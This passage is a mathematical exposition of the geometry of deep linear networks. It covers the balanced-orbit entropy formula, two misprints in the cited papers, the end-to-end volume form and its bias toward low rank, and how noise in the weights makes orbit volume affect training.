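The stretching factor is constant, so integrating it over $N-1$ copies of the orthogonal group multiplies it by $c_d^{\,N-1}$. Taking the logarithm gives Menon and Yu's formula.

Rescaling $X$ gives a check on the formula. Multiplying $X$ by $t$ multiplies every layer by $t^{1/N}$. The orbit has dimension $(N-1)d(d-1)/2$, so its volume should be multiplied by $t^{(N-1)d(d-1)/(2N)}$. In the formula, each of the $d(d-1)/2$ fractions is multiplied by $t^{2-2/N}$ and its square root by $t^{1-1/N}$, so the product of the square roots gives the same power of $t$.

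### What comes from random matrix theory

Menon and Yu write the product of the fractions as a ratio of two Vandermonde determinants. The Vandermonde determinant of the numbers $a_1,\dots,a_d$ is the determinant of the matrix whose rows contain their powers from 0 to $d-1$. For three numbers,

$$\det\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ a_1 & a_2 & a_3 \\ a_1^2 & a_2^2 & a_3^2 \end{pmatrix} = (a_2-a_1)(a_3-a_1)(a_3-a_2).$$

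In general it is the product of all the differences, so it vanishes whenever two of the numbers coincide. In this notation, $\mathrm{van}(A)$ is the Vandermonde determinant of the diagonal entries of $A$, and

$$\mathrm{vol} = c_d^{\,N-1}\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{van}(\Sigma^2)}{\mathrm{van}(\Sigma^{2/N})}} .$$

For example, suppose the singular values are 3, 2 and 1 and the depth is 2. Apart from signs, which cancel, the numerator is the product of the differences of 9, 4 and 1, which is $5\cdot8\cdot3 = 120$. The denominator is the product of the differences of 3, 2 and 1, which is 2, so the ratio is 60. At depth 2 every fraction reduces to a sum of two singular values, which gives the same result, $(3+2)(3+1)(2+1) = 60$.

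Vandermonde determinants are common in random matrix theory, where they measure how many matrices share a given set of eigenvalues. Życzkowski and Sommers (2003), in *Hilbert-Schmidt volume of the set of mixed quantum states*, derive this factor for real symmetric matrices $M = O\,\mathrm{diag}(\mu_1,\dots,\mu_d)\,O^T$. Rotating $O$ through a small angle in the plane of eigenvectors $i$ and $j$ moves $M$ by $\sqrt2\,|\mu_i-\mu_j|$ times the angle. The volume of the set of symmetric matrices with these eigenvalues is therefore proportional to the product of $|\mu_i-\mu_j|$ over all pairs. For $2\times2$ matrices, the set is a circle of length $\sqrt2\,\pi\,|\mu_1-\mu_2|$, which shrinks to a point when the eigenvalues coincide because rotation leaves a multiple of the identity unchanged.

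According to Menon, the corresponding formula for complex Hermitian matrices inspired the one for deep linear networks. Both derivations describe the set by rotations, find how far each rotation moves a matrix, and multiply the results. The denominator is new and comes from how hidden rotations act. A rotation of a symmetric matrix acts on both sides of the same matrix, so its effects cancel when two eigenvalues are equal. A hidden rotation instead acts on the left of one layer and on the right of the next. Even when $\Lambda$ is a multiple of the identity, applying one hidden rotation by itself moves both layers, so the orbit does not collapse.

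### Two misprints

In Menon and Yu's paper the constant appears as

$$c_d = 2^{d(d+3)/2}\prod_{r=1}^d\frac{\pi^{r/2}}{\Gamma(r/2)},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. At $d = 2$ the product is $\pi$, so this gives $32\pi \approx 100.5$. The two circles require $4\sqrt2\,\pi \approx 17.8$. The power of 2 should be $d(d+3)/4$, which is the exponent that Życzkowski and Sommers obtain, and they also list the value $4\sqrt2\,\pi$ for $d = 2$.

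The correct exponent can be derived column by column. The first column of an orthogonal matrix can be any point on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, the second any point on that sphere perpendicular to the first, and so on. Multiplying the areas of these spheres gives $\prod_r 2\pi^{r/2}/\Gamma(r/2)$, which contains the factor $2^d$. This is the volume when rotations are measured by angle. In the Euclidean metric on matrix entries, a rotation through a small angle $\theta$ moves the matrix a distance $\sqrt2\,\theta$, so each of the $d(d-1)/2$ coordinate planes contributes another factor of $\sqrt2$. The total power of 2 is therefore $d + d(d-1)/4 = d(d+3)/4$.

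This error does not affect comparisons between matrices at a fixed depth and width, since $c_d$ does not depend on $X$, but it does make the computed volume wrong. With three layers of width 100, the printed constant makes the entropy too large by about 3,570.

The other misprint is in the eigenvectors of $H_{kl}$. Menon and Yu find the determinant by diagonalising the matrix, and they print the eigenvector matrix as $\sqrt{2/(N-1)}\,\sin(2pq\pi/N)$, where $p$ and $q$ run from 1 to $N-1$. At depth 2 there is one entry, which should be 1 or $-1$, but $\sin\pi = 0$. At depth 3 the printed rows are $(0.87, -0.87)$ and $(-0.87, 0.87)$, so the matrix is not even invertible. The standard sine basis is

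$$S_{pq} = \sqrt{\frac2N}\,\sin\frac{pq\pi}{N},$$

which gives 1 at depth 2 and the rows $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0.71, -0.71)$ at depth 3.

The printed eigenvalues, $\lambda_k^2+\lambda_l^2-2\lambda_k\lambda_l\cos(p\pi/N)$, are correct. At depth 3, with $a=\lambda_k^2$ and $b=\lambda_l^2$, their product is the expected $(a+b)^2-ab = a^2+ab+b^2$. The entropy formula therefore holds, and the recurrence used by Contreras and colleagues proves it without eigenvectors.

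The eigenvectors describe how the hidden rotations combine. At depth 10 with $\lambda_k = \lambda_l = \lambda$, the eigenvector that varies slowly with depth has eigenvalue $0.098\lambda^2$, and the one that alternates from layer to layer has eigenvalue $3.90\lambda^2$. For rotations of the same overall size, turning neighbouring hidden matrices in opposite directions therefore moves the weights about six times as far as turning them together.

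### How the entropy depends on the singular values

In the form with differences, it is hard to see what happens when singular values come close together. The geometric sum from the proof avoids this difficulty:

$$\frac{\sigma_i^2-\sigma_j^2}{\sigma_i^{2/N}-\sigma_j^{2/N}} = \sum_{m=0}^{N-1}\sigma_i^{2(N-1-m)/N}\,\sigma_j^{2m/N} .$$

Every term on the right is positive, and none decreases when a singular value grows. So $S(X)$ strictly increases with every singular value when the depth and width are both at least 2.

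When $\sigma_i = \sigma_j = \sigma$, all $N$ terms are equal and the sum is $N\sigma^{2-2/N}$, which is finite and positive. Menon and Yu treat this case by taking a limit, but the orbit also remains well behaved. Two singular value decompositions of $X$ can then differ by a more general orthogonal matrix than a change of signs, but this matrix still commutes with $\Lambda$, so the hidden matrices can absorb it in the same way. The formula thus gives the volume for every invertible $X$, and it contains no repulsion between singular values like the repulsion between eigenvalues in random matrix theory.

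The next table gives the volume for several $2\times2$ matrices. At depth 3 the orbit is a surface with area $32\pi^2\sqrt{\sigma_1^{4/3}+\sigma_1^{2/3}\sigma_2^{2/3}+\sigma_2^{4/3}}$.

| $\sigma_1,\ \sigma_2$ | Orbit length at depth 2 | Orbit area at depth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 25.1 | 547 |
| 1.5, 0.5 | 25.1 | 541 |
| 1.99, 0.01 | 25.1 | 507 |
| 3, 1 | 35.5 | 860 |
| 1, 0.01 | 17.9 | 323 |

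The first three matrices have the same nuclear norm. At depth 2 their orbits are equally long, but at depth 3 the orbit's area is largest when the singular values are equal. The difference is small, since the orbit of the nearly singular matrix has about 93% of the area of the identity's orbit. Overall size matters much more, since tripling both singular values of the identity would multiply the area by $3^{2/3}$, or about 2.1.

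Depth also changes how steeply the entropy rises when a singular value is near zero. At depth 2 and width 2, the slope of $S$ in either singular value is $1/(2(\sigma_1+\sigma_2))$, which stays finite as $\sigma_2$ shrinks. At depth 3, the sum contains $\sigma_2^{2/3}$, whose slope at zero is infinite. With $\sigma_1 = 1$ and $\sigma_2 = 0.001$, the slope of $S$ there is 3.4 in $\sigma_2$ and 0.66 in $\sigma_1$. The entropy term by itself would therefore favour raising the small singular value, the opposite of a preference for low rank.

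### When singular values reach zero

If only one singular value tends to zero, every fraction keeps a positive limit, and so does the volume. If two or more do, the fraction for each pair of them tends to zero and the entropy falls to $-\infty$. Suppose $k$ singular values all shrink in proportion to $\varepsilon$. The volume then shrinks like

$$\varepsilon^{(1-1/N)\,k(k-1)/2} .$$

This power matches the loss of dimension at lower rank. The orbit loses $(N-1)k(k-1)/2$ dimensions, and its extent in each is proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/N}$.

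The effect is large for matrices of ordinary size. When a $100\times100$ matrix at depth 3 approaches rank 5, as in the completion experiments of Arora, Hu and colleagues, 95 singular values shrink and the power of $\varepsilon$ is about 2,977. Each time these values halve, the entropy falls by at least 2,063. Balanced gradient flow from an invertible start keeps $X$ invertible at every finite time, so the formula applies throughout such a run, as $X$ moves towards matrices with smaller and smaller orbits.

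The theorem does not cover the low-rank limit itself. Both Menon and Yu and Contreras and colleagues restrict their formulas to invertible matrices. At rank $r$ only the first $r$ columns of each hidden matrix affect the weights, but we can compute the inner products as before. A pair of nonzero singular values contributes the same fraction, a pair with one zero contributes $\sigma_i^{2-2/N}$, and a pair of zeros contributes no motion at all. The logarithm of the volume at rank $r$ is then

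$$(N-1)\log\frac{c_d}{c_{d-r}} + \frac12\sum_{i<j\le r}\log\frac{\sigma_i^2-\sigma_j^2}{\sigma_i^{2/N}-\sigma_j^{2/N}} + (d-r)\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)\sum_{i\le r}\log\sigma_i ,$$

with $c_0 = 1$. At rank $d-1$ the constant $c_1 = 2$ makes the volume smaller than the limit from invertible matrices by a factor of $2^{N-1}$. For the $2\times2$ all-ones matrix at depth 2, with singular values 2 and 0, the orbit has length $4\pi \approx 12.6$, while invertible matrices close to it have orbits of length about 25.1.

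The entropy formula contains no length scale and gives no way to compare ranks whose orbits have different dimensions. A theory could make the comparison by introducing such a scale, for example the size of the noise in the weights. Menon also writes that a full account of the model would have to explain the singularities at repeated zero singular values.

### Very deep networks

As the depth grows, the orbit gains dimensions without limit and its volume has no limit of its own. The dependence on $X$ does settle down. For large $N$, $\sigma^{2/N}$ is approximately $1+\tfrac1N\log\sigma^2$, so each fraction is approximately

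$$N\,\frac{\sigma_i^2-\sigma_j^2}{\log\sigma_i^2-\log\sigma_j^2} .$$

Menon and Yu subtract the terms that grow with depth, $(N-1)\log c_d$ and $\tfrac{d(d-1)}4\log N$, neither of which depends on $X$. The remainder tends to the renormalised entropy

$$S_\infty(X) = \frac12\sum_{i<j}\log\frac{\sigma_i^2-\sigma_j^2}{\log\sigma_i^2-\log\sigma_j^2} .$$

Menon's earlier survey gives this expression without the factor $\tfrac12$. The factor should be there because the finite-depth volume in the same survey contains a square root. Omitting it would double the entropy's contribution to the free energy.

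The fraction in $S_\infty$ is the logarithmic mean of $\sigma_i^2$ and $\sigma_j^2$, which lies between their geometric and arithmetic means. When both singular values equal $\sigma$, the mean is $\sigma^2$. As $\sigma_j$ tends to zero, the mean also tends to zero, though very slowly. At infinite depth, the entropy therefore tends to $-\infty$ when a single singular value vanishes, whereas at any finite depth two must vanish.

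For singular values 1 and 0.01, the entropy after the subtraction is $-0.90$ at depth 10, $-1.09$ at depth 100 and $-1.11$ in the limit. Reducing the smaller value to one millionth lowers the limit only to $-1.66$. This divergence makes much difference only if the network is extremely deep and a singular value is extremely small.

No weight space corresponds to the limit. The end-to-end matrix and its entropy still make sense, but the entropy no longer measures the volume of a set of finite lists of layers. Menon leaves open whether some limiting geometry could replace the weight space.

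### Complex and quaternionic weights

Contreras and colleagues extended the formula to weights that are complex numbers or quaternions. Quaternions are numbers with four real components, and their product depends on the order of the factors. Let $\nu$ be the number of real components, so that $\nu$ is 1, 2 or 4, and let $c_{d,\nu}$ be the volume of the group that replaces the orthogonal matrices. The entropy is

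$$S(X) = (N-1)\log c_{d,\nu} + \frac\nu2\sum_{i<j}\log\frac{\sigma_i^2-\sigma_j^2}{\sigma_i^{2/N}-\sigma_j^{2/N}} + (\nu-1)\left(\frac d2\log N + \Big(1-\frac1N\Big)\sum_i\log\sigma_i\right).$$

The factor $\nu$ multiplying the sum appears because each pair of axes now allows $\nu$ independent rotations, all with the same tridiagonal matrix. The last term is new and depends on $X$ through the product of its singular values, which is the absolute value of the determinant when $X$ is real or complex.

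The case of two complex scalar weights shows where this term comes from. Balance requires $|w_1| = |w_2| = \sqrt{|x|}$, where $x = w_1 w_2$. For a given nonzero $x$, only two pairs of real weights satisfy this, but with complex weights we can multiply $w_1$ by any $e^{i\theta}$ and $w_2$ by $e^{-i\theta}$. The balanced orbit is therefore a circle of radius $\sqrt{2|x|}$, which shrinks to a point as $x$ tends to zero.

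For matrices, each singular direction has its own phase in every hidden layer. Changing the phases along one direction gives a tridiagonal matrix with $2\lambda_i^2$ on the diagonal and $-\lambda_i^2$ on the two adjacent diagonals. Its determinant is $N\sigma_i^{2-2/N}$, and each singular value contributes $\nu-1$ such blocks. Real orthogonal matrices allow only changes of sign, which are isolated and contribute no length.

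The extra term penalises low rank more strongly. When one singular value vanishes, the entropy can stay finite at finite depth if the weights are real, but it goes to $-\infty$ at every depth of 2 or more if they are complex or quaternionic.

In the extension, Contreras and colleagues also compared the orbit volume with the density of the end-to-end volume, which is the amount of that volume per unit of ordinary volume in the space of matrices. For complex weights, the orbit volume times the square root of this density is the same for every $X$ with distinct nonzero singular values, so among these matrices, those with larger orbit volumes have lower densities. For real weights, the product is proportional to $|\det X|^{-(1-1/N)/2}$, so it grows without bound as $X$ approaches a singular matrix.

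## The volume form on end-to-end matrices and its pull towards low rank

The end-to-end volume comes from the equation that $X$ obeys under balanced training. That equation has the form

$$\dot X = -\mathcal A_X\big(E'(X)\big), \qquad \mathcal A_X(Z) = \sum_{p=1}^{N}(XX^T)^{\frac{N-p}{N}}\,Z\,(X^TX)^{\frac{p-1}{N}} .$$

At depth 2 or more, $X$ does not generally move in the direction $-E'(X)$, which is steepest descent in the ordinary sense. But steepest descent means the largest drop in loss per unit of distance, so the direction depends on how we measure distance. Bah, Rauhut and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Deep Linear Neural Networks*, found a measure of distance that makes balanced training steepest descent. For invertible $X$, a small change $Z$ has squared length

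$$g^N(Z,Z) = \operatorname{Tr}\big(Z^T\mathcal A_X^{-1}(Z)\big).$$

This rule is the metric $g^N$. To check it, let $G$ be the gradient of the loss in this metric. By definition, the inner product of $G$ with any change $Z$ must equal the rate at which $Z$ changes the loss, so $\operatorname{Tr}(G^T\mathcal A_X^{-1}(Z)) = \operatorname{Tr}(E'(X)^TZ)$. Since $\mathcal A_X$ is symmetric, $G = \mathcal A_X(E'(X))$, which is the right-hand side of the training equation without its minus sign.

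The same definition works on matrices of any fixed rank if we allow only changes that preserve the rank. Balanced training preserves the rank at all finite times, so the rank can drop only in the limit. Bah and colleagues give an example with two scalar weights where this fails without balance. If the weights start at $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 1$ and the target product is 1, then their product $X$ starts at zero, but $w_1$ immediately grows and the rank rises to 1.

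### The spectrum of the metric

Let $u_i$ and $v_j$ be the left and right singular vectors of $X$. Then $XX^T$ multiplies $u_i$ by $\sigma_i^2$, and $X^TX$ multiplies $v_j$ by $\sigma_j^2$. Each term of $\mathcal A_X$ therefore multiplies the matrix $u_iv_j^T$ by a number, and the eigenvalue is the sum of these numbers:

$$h_{ij} = \sum_{p=1}^{N}\sigma_i^{2(N-p)/N}\,\sigma_j^{2(p-1)/N} .$$

For $i \ne j$ this is the fraction in the entropy formula. For $i = j$ it is $N\sigma_i^{2-2/N}$.

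A unit change of $X$ in the direction $u_iv_j^T$ has length $1/\sqrt{h_{ij}}$. At depth 2 with singular values 1 and 0.01, this length is 0.71 in the direction of the large singular value, 7.1 in the direction of the small one, and about 1.0 in the two mixed directions. When the loss has the same slope in each direction, $X$ moves at speeds proportional to $h_{ij}$, so the small singular value changes 100 times more slowly than the large one.

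### Where the metric comes from

Menon and Yu's theorem explains these lengths by how far the weights have to move. At a balanced configuration, every small change of the weights that keeps them balanced splits into a vertical part, which moves along the balanced orbit and leaves $X$ unchanged, and a horizontal part, which is perpendicular to the orbit. A map is a Riemannian submersion if it reaches every direction in its target and preserves the length of every horizontal change. Menon and Yu proved that multiplying the layers is such a map from the balanced weights to the matrices $X$ with the metric $g^N$.

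Their proof constructs an orthonormal basis of the balanced changes, but a shorter argument uses the conservation law. Let $J$ be the linear map that takes a small change in the weights to the resulting change in $X$. Gradient flow moves the weights at the rate $-J^TE'(X)$, so it moves $X$ at the rate $-JJ^TE'(X)$. Therefore $JJ^T = \mathcal A_X$ at balanced weights.

Now take any matrix $P$. It is the derivative of the loss $\operatorname{Tr}(P^TX)$, and training on any loss preserves balance, so $J^TP$ is a balanced change. It is also perpendicular to every change that leaves $X$ fixed. The changes of this form fill a space of dimension $d^2$, which is the number of horizontal directions, so they include every horizontal change. The squared length of $J^TP$ is $\operatorname{Tr}(P^T\mathcal A_X(P))$. The resulting change of $X$ is $Z = \mathcal A_X(P)$, whose squared length in $g^N$ is

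$$\operatorname{Tr}\big(Z^T\mathcal A_X^{-1}(Z)\big) = \operatorname{Tr}\big(P^T\mathcal A_X(P)\big),$$

the same number. Since $J^TP$ is perpendicular to the whole fibre, allowing unbalanced changes from the same point would not give a shorter way to produce $Z$.

Menon notes that one case of this geometry was already known. At depth 2, with the second layer equal to the transpose of the first, the construction gives the Bures–Wasserstein metric on positive definite matrices.

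### The volume form

Consider a small box in the space of matrices with its sides along the directions $u_iv_j^T$. The metric multiplies each side by $1/\sqrt{h_{ij}}$, so the amount of end-to-end volume per unit of ordinary volume is

$$\rho(X) = \prod_{i,j} h_{ij}^{-1/2} = N^{-d/2}\,|\det X|^{-(1-1/N)}\prod_{i<j}\frac{\sigma_i^{2/N}-\sigma_j^{2/N}}{\sigma_i^2-\sigma_j^2} .$$

The volume form looks simpler in terms of the singular value decomposition $X = Q_N\Sigma Q_0^T$. In these coordinates ordinary volume contains the factor $\prod_{i<j}(\sigma_i^2-\sigma_j^2)$, which cancels the denominators. Up to a constant, the end-to-end volume form is

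$$\det(\Sigma)^{-(1-1/N)}\;\mathrm{van}(\Sigma^{2/N})\;d\Sigma\,dQ_0\,dQ_N .$$

The Vandermonde factor vanishes when two singular values coincide, but this comes from the coordinates. The density $\rho$ itself stays positive there.

This result first appeared in *Deep Linear Networks for Matrix Completion*, with a negative power of the determinant. Menon and Yu's 2025 paper and Menon's survey both quote the theorem with a positive power. The case $d = 1$ shows that the negative power is correct. The only eigenvalue is then $Nx^{2-2/N}$, so the density is $x^{-(1-1/N)}/\sqrt N$. At depth 2 this is $1/\sqrt{2x}$, the rate at which the balanced point $(\sqrt x,\sqrt x)$ moves as $x$ changes. The positive power would instead give a depth-2 density proportional to $\sqrt x$, which vanishes at zero rather than diverging.

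### How much volume lies near low rank

If $k$ singular values shrink in proportion to $\varepsilon$, the density grows like $\varepsilon^{-(1-1/N)k^2}$. A high density does not by itself mean a large volume, because the matrices near low rank occupy little ordinary volume. In a bounded region, the matrices within a distance of order $s$ of the rank-$r$ matrices have ordinary volume of order $s^{k^2}$, where $k = d-r$.

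To find their end-to-end volume, measure the $k$ small singular values in units of $s$. The determinant contributes $s^{-k(1-1/N)}$, each of the $k(k-1)/2$ differences between small singular values contributes $s^{2/N}$, and the $k$ integration variables contribute $s^k$. The exponents add up to

$$-k\Big(1-\frac1N\Big) + \frac{k(k-1)}{N} + k = \frac{k^2}{N},$$

so the volume is of order $s^{(d-r)^2/N}$. This is the ordinary power law with $s$ replaced by $s^{1/N}$, the size of the corresponding singular values in each layer.

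For $2\times2$ matrices with $\sigma_1$ below any fixed bound, the share of the end-to-end volume with $\sigma_2 < c\,\sigma_1$ is $\tfrac32q-\tfrac12q^3$, where $q = c^{1/N}$ and $N$ is the depth. With $c = 0.01$, the share is 1.5% at depth 1, where the end-to-end volume is ordinary volume, and rises to 15% at depth 2, 32% at depth 3 and 82% at depth 10.

For large matrices, low rank remains extremely rare even by this measure. With $d = 100$ and $r = 5$, halving $s$ divides the ordinary volume by about $2^{9025}$ and the end-to-end volume at depth 3 by about $2^{3008}$.

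### Infinite depth

Dividing $\mathcal A_X$ by $N$ only rescales the metric, and the result has a limit as the depth grows. *Deep Linear Networks for Matrix Completion* gives the limiting eigenvalues as

$$\frac{\sigma_i^2-\sigma_j^2}{\log\sigma_i^2-\log\sigma_j^2}\quad(i\ne j), \qquad \sigma_i^2\quad(i=j).$$

The end-to-end matrix still follows steepest descent in this metric.

At width one, a small change $dx$ at $x$ has length $dx/x$, so the interval from 0 to 1 is infinitely long. In general, every singular matrix is infinitely far from the invertible ones, and any neighbourhood of a singular matrix contains infinite volume. In terms of $\ell_i = \log\sigma_i$, the volume form is proportional to $\prod_{i<j}(\ell_i-\ell_j)\,d\ell_1\cdots d\ell_d\,dQ_0\,dQ_N$. The product of differences is the Vandermonde factor that also appears for real symmetric matrices.

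### Implicit bias as a bias towards volume

In the same paper, Cohen, Menon and Veraszto proposed that the implicit bias from small starting weights is towards high state-space volume, their name for the end-to-end volume. They tested the idea by solving the equation for $X$ numerically, without simulating the layers. In most experiments they started from $X$ with independent normal entries of standard deviation 0.001, so the starting matrices were not sampled from the end-to-end volume.

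In the $20\times20$ diagonal completion problem, they ran about 300 trials at each depth. The results at depth 10 and infinite depth were nearly identical, with strong concentration near rank 1. They then ran about 3,000 trials at each of depths 5, 10, 20 and infinity on a $2\times2$ problem with diagonal entries 0.587 and 1.447. The final matrices gathered along the curve of rank-1 completions, especially near its two corners, which are the points closest to the origin. The concentration was sharper at greater depth, as it is for the volume density.

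Every point of the curve has rank 1, so low rank alone cannot explain the clustering at the corners. The volume density, however, varies along the curve. When both diagonal entries are 1, the rank-1 completions have off-diagonal entries $\gamma$ and $1/\gamma$. At infinite depth and a small distance $\eta$ from the curve, the density grows like $|\log\eta|/\eta$, with a coefficient that depends on $\gamma$. At $\eta = 0.001$, the formula gives a density almost six times as high near $\gamma = 1$ as near $\gamma = 3$.

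Three further experiments varied the choice of possible solutions:

- **One rank-1 completion.** With three entries of a $2\times2$ matrix known, only one value of the fourth gives rank 1. All 1,000 runs at infinite depth converged to it. Rank and volume predict the same result here.
- **Many completions of the same rank.** With six entries of a $3\times3$ matrix known, the lowest possible rank was 2, and a two-parameter family of completions had that rank. Most of 500 runs, from starting entries with standard deviation 0.02, ended near one member of the family, called $M$. Monte Carlo integration found more volume near $M$ than near 24 randomly chosen members, in some cases by several orders of magnitude.
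- **Rank 1 from the start.** At depth 20, the starting matrices for the $2\times2$ problem were normal samples with the smaller singular value set to zero. Balanced training preserves rank, so these runs stayed at rank 1. The volume density on rank-1 matrices is proportional to $\sigma^{-3(1-1/N)}$, where $\sigma$ is the only nonzero singular value, so it predicts the completions with the smallest $\sigma$. The 1,072 runs clustered near that minimum, 2.03.

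The last two experiments are evidence against an explanation by rank alone, but they do not separate the effect of volume from that of matrix size. On rank-1 matrices, the completions with the highest density also have the smallest norm. In the $3\times3$ experiment, the missing entries of $M$ are about 1.1, $-0.2$ and $-1.9$, while two of the missing entries in each comparison matrix were drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 10. The comparison matrices were therefore mostly much larger, and the density falls as the larger singular values grow. According to the paper, $M$ was also an arbitrary point in the cluster, so other points may have even more volume around them, and the relation could not yet be quantified.

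The end-to-end volume is nine-dimensional for $3\times3$ matrices, but the perfect fits in the Monte Carlo calculation form a three-dimensional set. The calculation integrates the nine-dimensional density over small cubes in that set. The metric also defines a three-dimensional volume on the set itself, which generally differs, and the proposal does not establish which of the two should predict training.

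A larger problem is that the final effective rank depends on the starting weights. Chen (2025) repeated and extended these simulations in the thesis *Geodesics and Low Rank Behavior in the Deep Linear Network*, varying the standard deviation of the starting entries from 1 down to 0.005 for $25\times25$ matrices at infinite depth. The smallest standard deviations led to effective ranks close to 1, but large ones did not. When the standard deviation was $1/\sqrt d$, the average final effective rank grew by about 3 for every 5 units of width. The volume form is the same for all these runs, so it cannot by itself account for the difference.

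Chen also tracked the singular values during a $5\times5$ run. The small ones barely moved while the largest grew, which lowered the effective rank. The metric explains this pattern, since $X$ moves slowly in directions where the eigenvalues $h_{ij}$ are small. Small eigenvalues also make the volume density large. The density can therefore be high where training ends without influencing the path, since it does not appear in the noiseless training equation.

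### Orbit volume against end-to-end volume

The eigenvalues $h_{ij}$ also link the end-to-end volume to the orbit volume. For each pair $i<j$, the density $\rho$ contains $h_{ij}^{-1}$, because the directions $u_iv_j^T$ and $u_jv_i^T$ each contribute $h_{ij}^{-1/2}$. The orbit volume contains $h_{ij}^{1/2}$. Multiplying the orbit volume by $\sqrt\rho$ cancels every pair, so only the eigenvalues with $i = j$ remain. This explains the relation between the two volumes that Contreras and colleagues found. With its constant, the identity for real weights is

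$$\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal O_X)\,\sqrt{\rho(X)} = c_d^{\,N-1}N^{-d/4}\,|\det X|^{-\frac12(1-1/N)},$$

where $\mathcal O_X$ is the balanced orbit.

Among matrices with the same determinant, the orbit volume is therefore inversely proportional to $\sqrt\rho$. At depth 2, for example, the $2\times2$ identity matrix has about 5 times the density of a matrix with singular values 10 and 0.1, and its orbit is shorter by a factor of about 2.2. When the determinant varies, the orbit volume still tends to be smaller where the density is higher, but not always. The singular values 1.99 and 0.01 give the same orbit length as 1 and 1, but about 7 times the density. If at least two singular values tend to zero together, the orbit volume tends to zero and the density diverges.

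The two volumes are easy to confuse. Chen's thesis mentions the high volume near the rank-1 curve as a reason to add orbit entropy to the loss, but at infinite depth, which most of its simulations use, orbit entropy is $-\infty$ on that curve.

### Combining the two volumes

Because multiplying the layers is a Riemannian submersion, the volume of the balanced weights whose product lies in a given region of matrices is the integral of $\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal O_X)\,\rho(X)$ over that region. If balanced weights are drawn uniformly from a set bounded by a limit on $\sigma_1$, the density of $X$ is therefore proportional to $\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal O_X)\,\rho(X)$. The results below are derived from the two formulas, not taken from the papers.

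Multiplying the formulas gives

$$\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal O_X)\,\rho(X) \;\propto\; |\det X|^{-(1-1/N)}\prod_{i<j}h_{ij}^{-1/2} .$$

The orbit volume cancels half of each pair's contribution to $\rho$ but does not change the determinant factor, so the combined density still diverges near singular matrices. With $k$ singular values proportional to $\varepsilon$, it grows like $\varepsilon^{-(1-1/N)k(k+1)/2}$, compared with $\varepsilon^{-(1-1/N)k^2}$ for $\rho$ alone. The two rates agree for $k = 1$, and the combined density grows more slowly than $\rho$ for larger $k$.

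The next table compares the volumes near matrices of rank $d-k$. A smaller exponent means that low rank is less rare.

| Measure | Exponent of $s$ | $k=1$, depth 3 | $k=2$, depth 3 | $k=95$, depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary volume of matrices | $k^2$ | 1 | 4 | 9,025 |
| End-to-end volume | $k^2/N$ | 1/3 | 4/3 | 3,008 |
| Volume of balanced weights | $k^2/N + (1-1/N)\,k(k-1)/2$ | 1/3 | 2 | 5,985 |

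Counting dimensions confirms the last row. When the rank falls by $k$, the set of matrices loses $k^2$ dimensions and each balanced orbit loses another $(N-1)k(k-1)/2$. The small singular values of each layer are of order $s^{1/N}$, so the exponent is the total loss divided by $N$.

For $2\times2$ matrices, the share of balanced weights with $\sigma_2 < 0.01\,\sigma_1$ is 14% at depth 2, 29% at depth 3 and 75% at depth 10. These figures are slightly below the end-to-end shares of 15%, 32% and 82%, but far above the 1.5% share under ordinary volume.

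In larger matrices the combined density does not favour the lowest possible rank. As the depth grows, the exponent in the last row tends to $k(k-1)/2$, which is 0, 1 and 3 for $k = 1$, 2 and 3. The smallest singular value of a typical matrix then becomes negligible, but the second smallest usually does not. In a very deep network of width 20, uniformly distributed balanced weights would typically give a matrix close to rank 19, whereas the training runs that started from small weights ended close to rank 1.

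## How noise in the weights makes volume matter to training

Random motion of the weights can introduce the orbit volume into the equation for balanced training, which does not contain it when there is no noise. This can happen even when every random step points along the orbit and so leaves $X$ unchanged to first order.

### Tangential steps lead outwards

Suppose a point in the plane lies at distance $r$ from the origin and takes a short step of length $\epsilon$ along the tangent to its circle. By Pythagoras, its new distance is

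$$\sqrt{r^2+\epsilon^2} \approx r + \frac{\epsilon^2}{2r} .$$

A step in either direction increases the distance, so these steps do not cancel on average. In $d$ dimensions a sphere has $d-1$ tangent directions. If the random step in each of them has variance $dt$ during a short time $dt$, the squared length of the whole step averages $(d-1)\,dt$, and

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = \frac{d-1}{2r} .$$

The fluctuations average out over many small steps, so the point moves outward at a predictable rate, even though its position on the sphere is random.

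The area of the sphere is proportional to $r^{d-1}$, so the logarithm of the area has slope $(d-1)/r$, which is twice the drift. For any group of rotations, tangential noise likewise pushes a point across the orbits, with a drift equal to half the gradient of the logarithm of the orbit volume. The reason is the curvature of the orbits. Menon, Stromme and Vacher (2026), in *On the implicit regularization of Langevin dynamics with projected noise*, prove that the gradient of the log volume is minus the mean curvature vector, which measures how the orbit bends and, on a sphere, points inwards.

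The outward drift occurs because the steps are straight. If each step followed the arc of the circle, $r$ would stay constant. Brownian motion on a sphere has the same tangential noise, plus an inward drift that exactly cancels the outward one. A model in which orbit volume matters must therefore assume noise that is tangent to the orbit but does not curve with it.

### Eigenvalue repulsion as a model case

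A well-known example of this drift in random matrix theory is Dyson Brownian motion, which describes the eigenvalues of a matrix that takes small random steps. If a Hermitian matrix, the complex counterpart of a symmetric one, is diagonal with entries $x_1 > x_2$, the directions tangent to the set of matrices with the same eigenvalues are the off-diagonal ones. Adding a small off-diagonal entry $\epsilon$ raises the larger eigenvalue and lowers the smaller one, each by about $|\epsilon|^2/(x_1-x_2)$. Tangential noise therefore pushes the eigenvalues apart, most strongly when they are close.

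With tangential noise of variance $dt$ per direction, and noise across the orbits of variance $\kappa\,dt$, the eigenvalues follow

$$dx_i = \sum_{j\ne i}\frac{dt}{x_i-x_j} + \sqrt{\kappa}\,dB_i ,$$

where the $dB_i$ are independent random steps of variance $dt$. (In this section $\kappa$ is a ratio of noise strengths and no longer the weight penalty.) The orbit volume for Hermitian matrices is proportional to $\prod_{i<j}(x_i-x_j)^2$, and half the gradient of its logarithm is exactly the repulsion term. Huang, Inauen and Menon (2022), in *Dyson Brownian Motion and motion by mean curvature*, constructed the process in this way. At $\kappa=0$ the matrix still moves at random but its eigenvalues do not. For two eigenvalues, the square of the gap grows by 4 per unit of time, so a gap of 1 widens to 3 in two units.

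### The Riemannian Langevin equation

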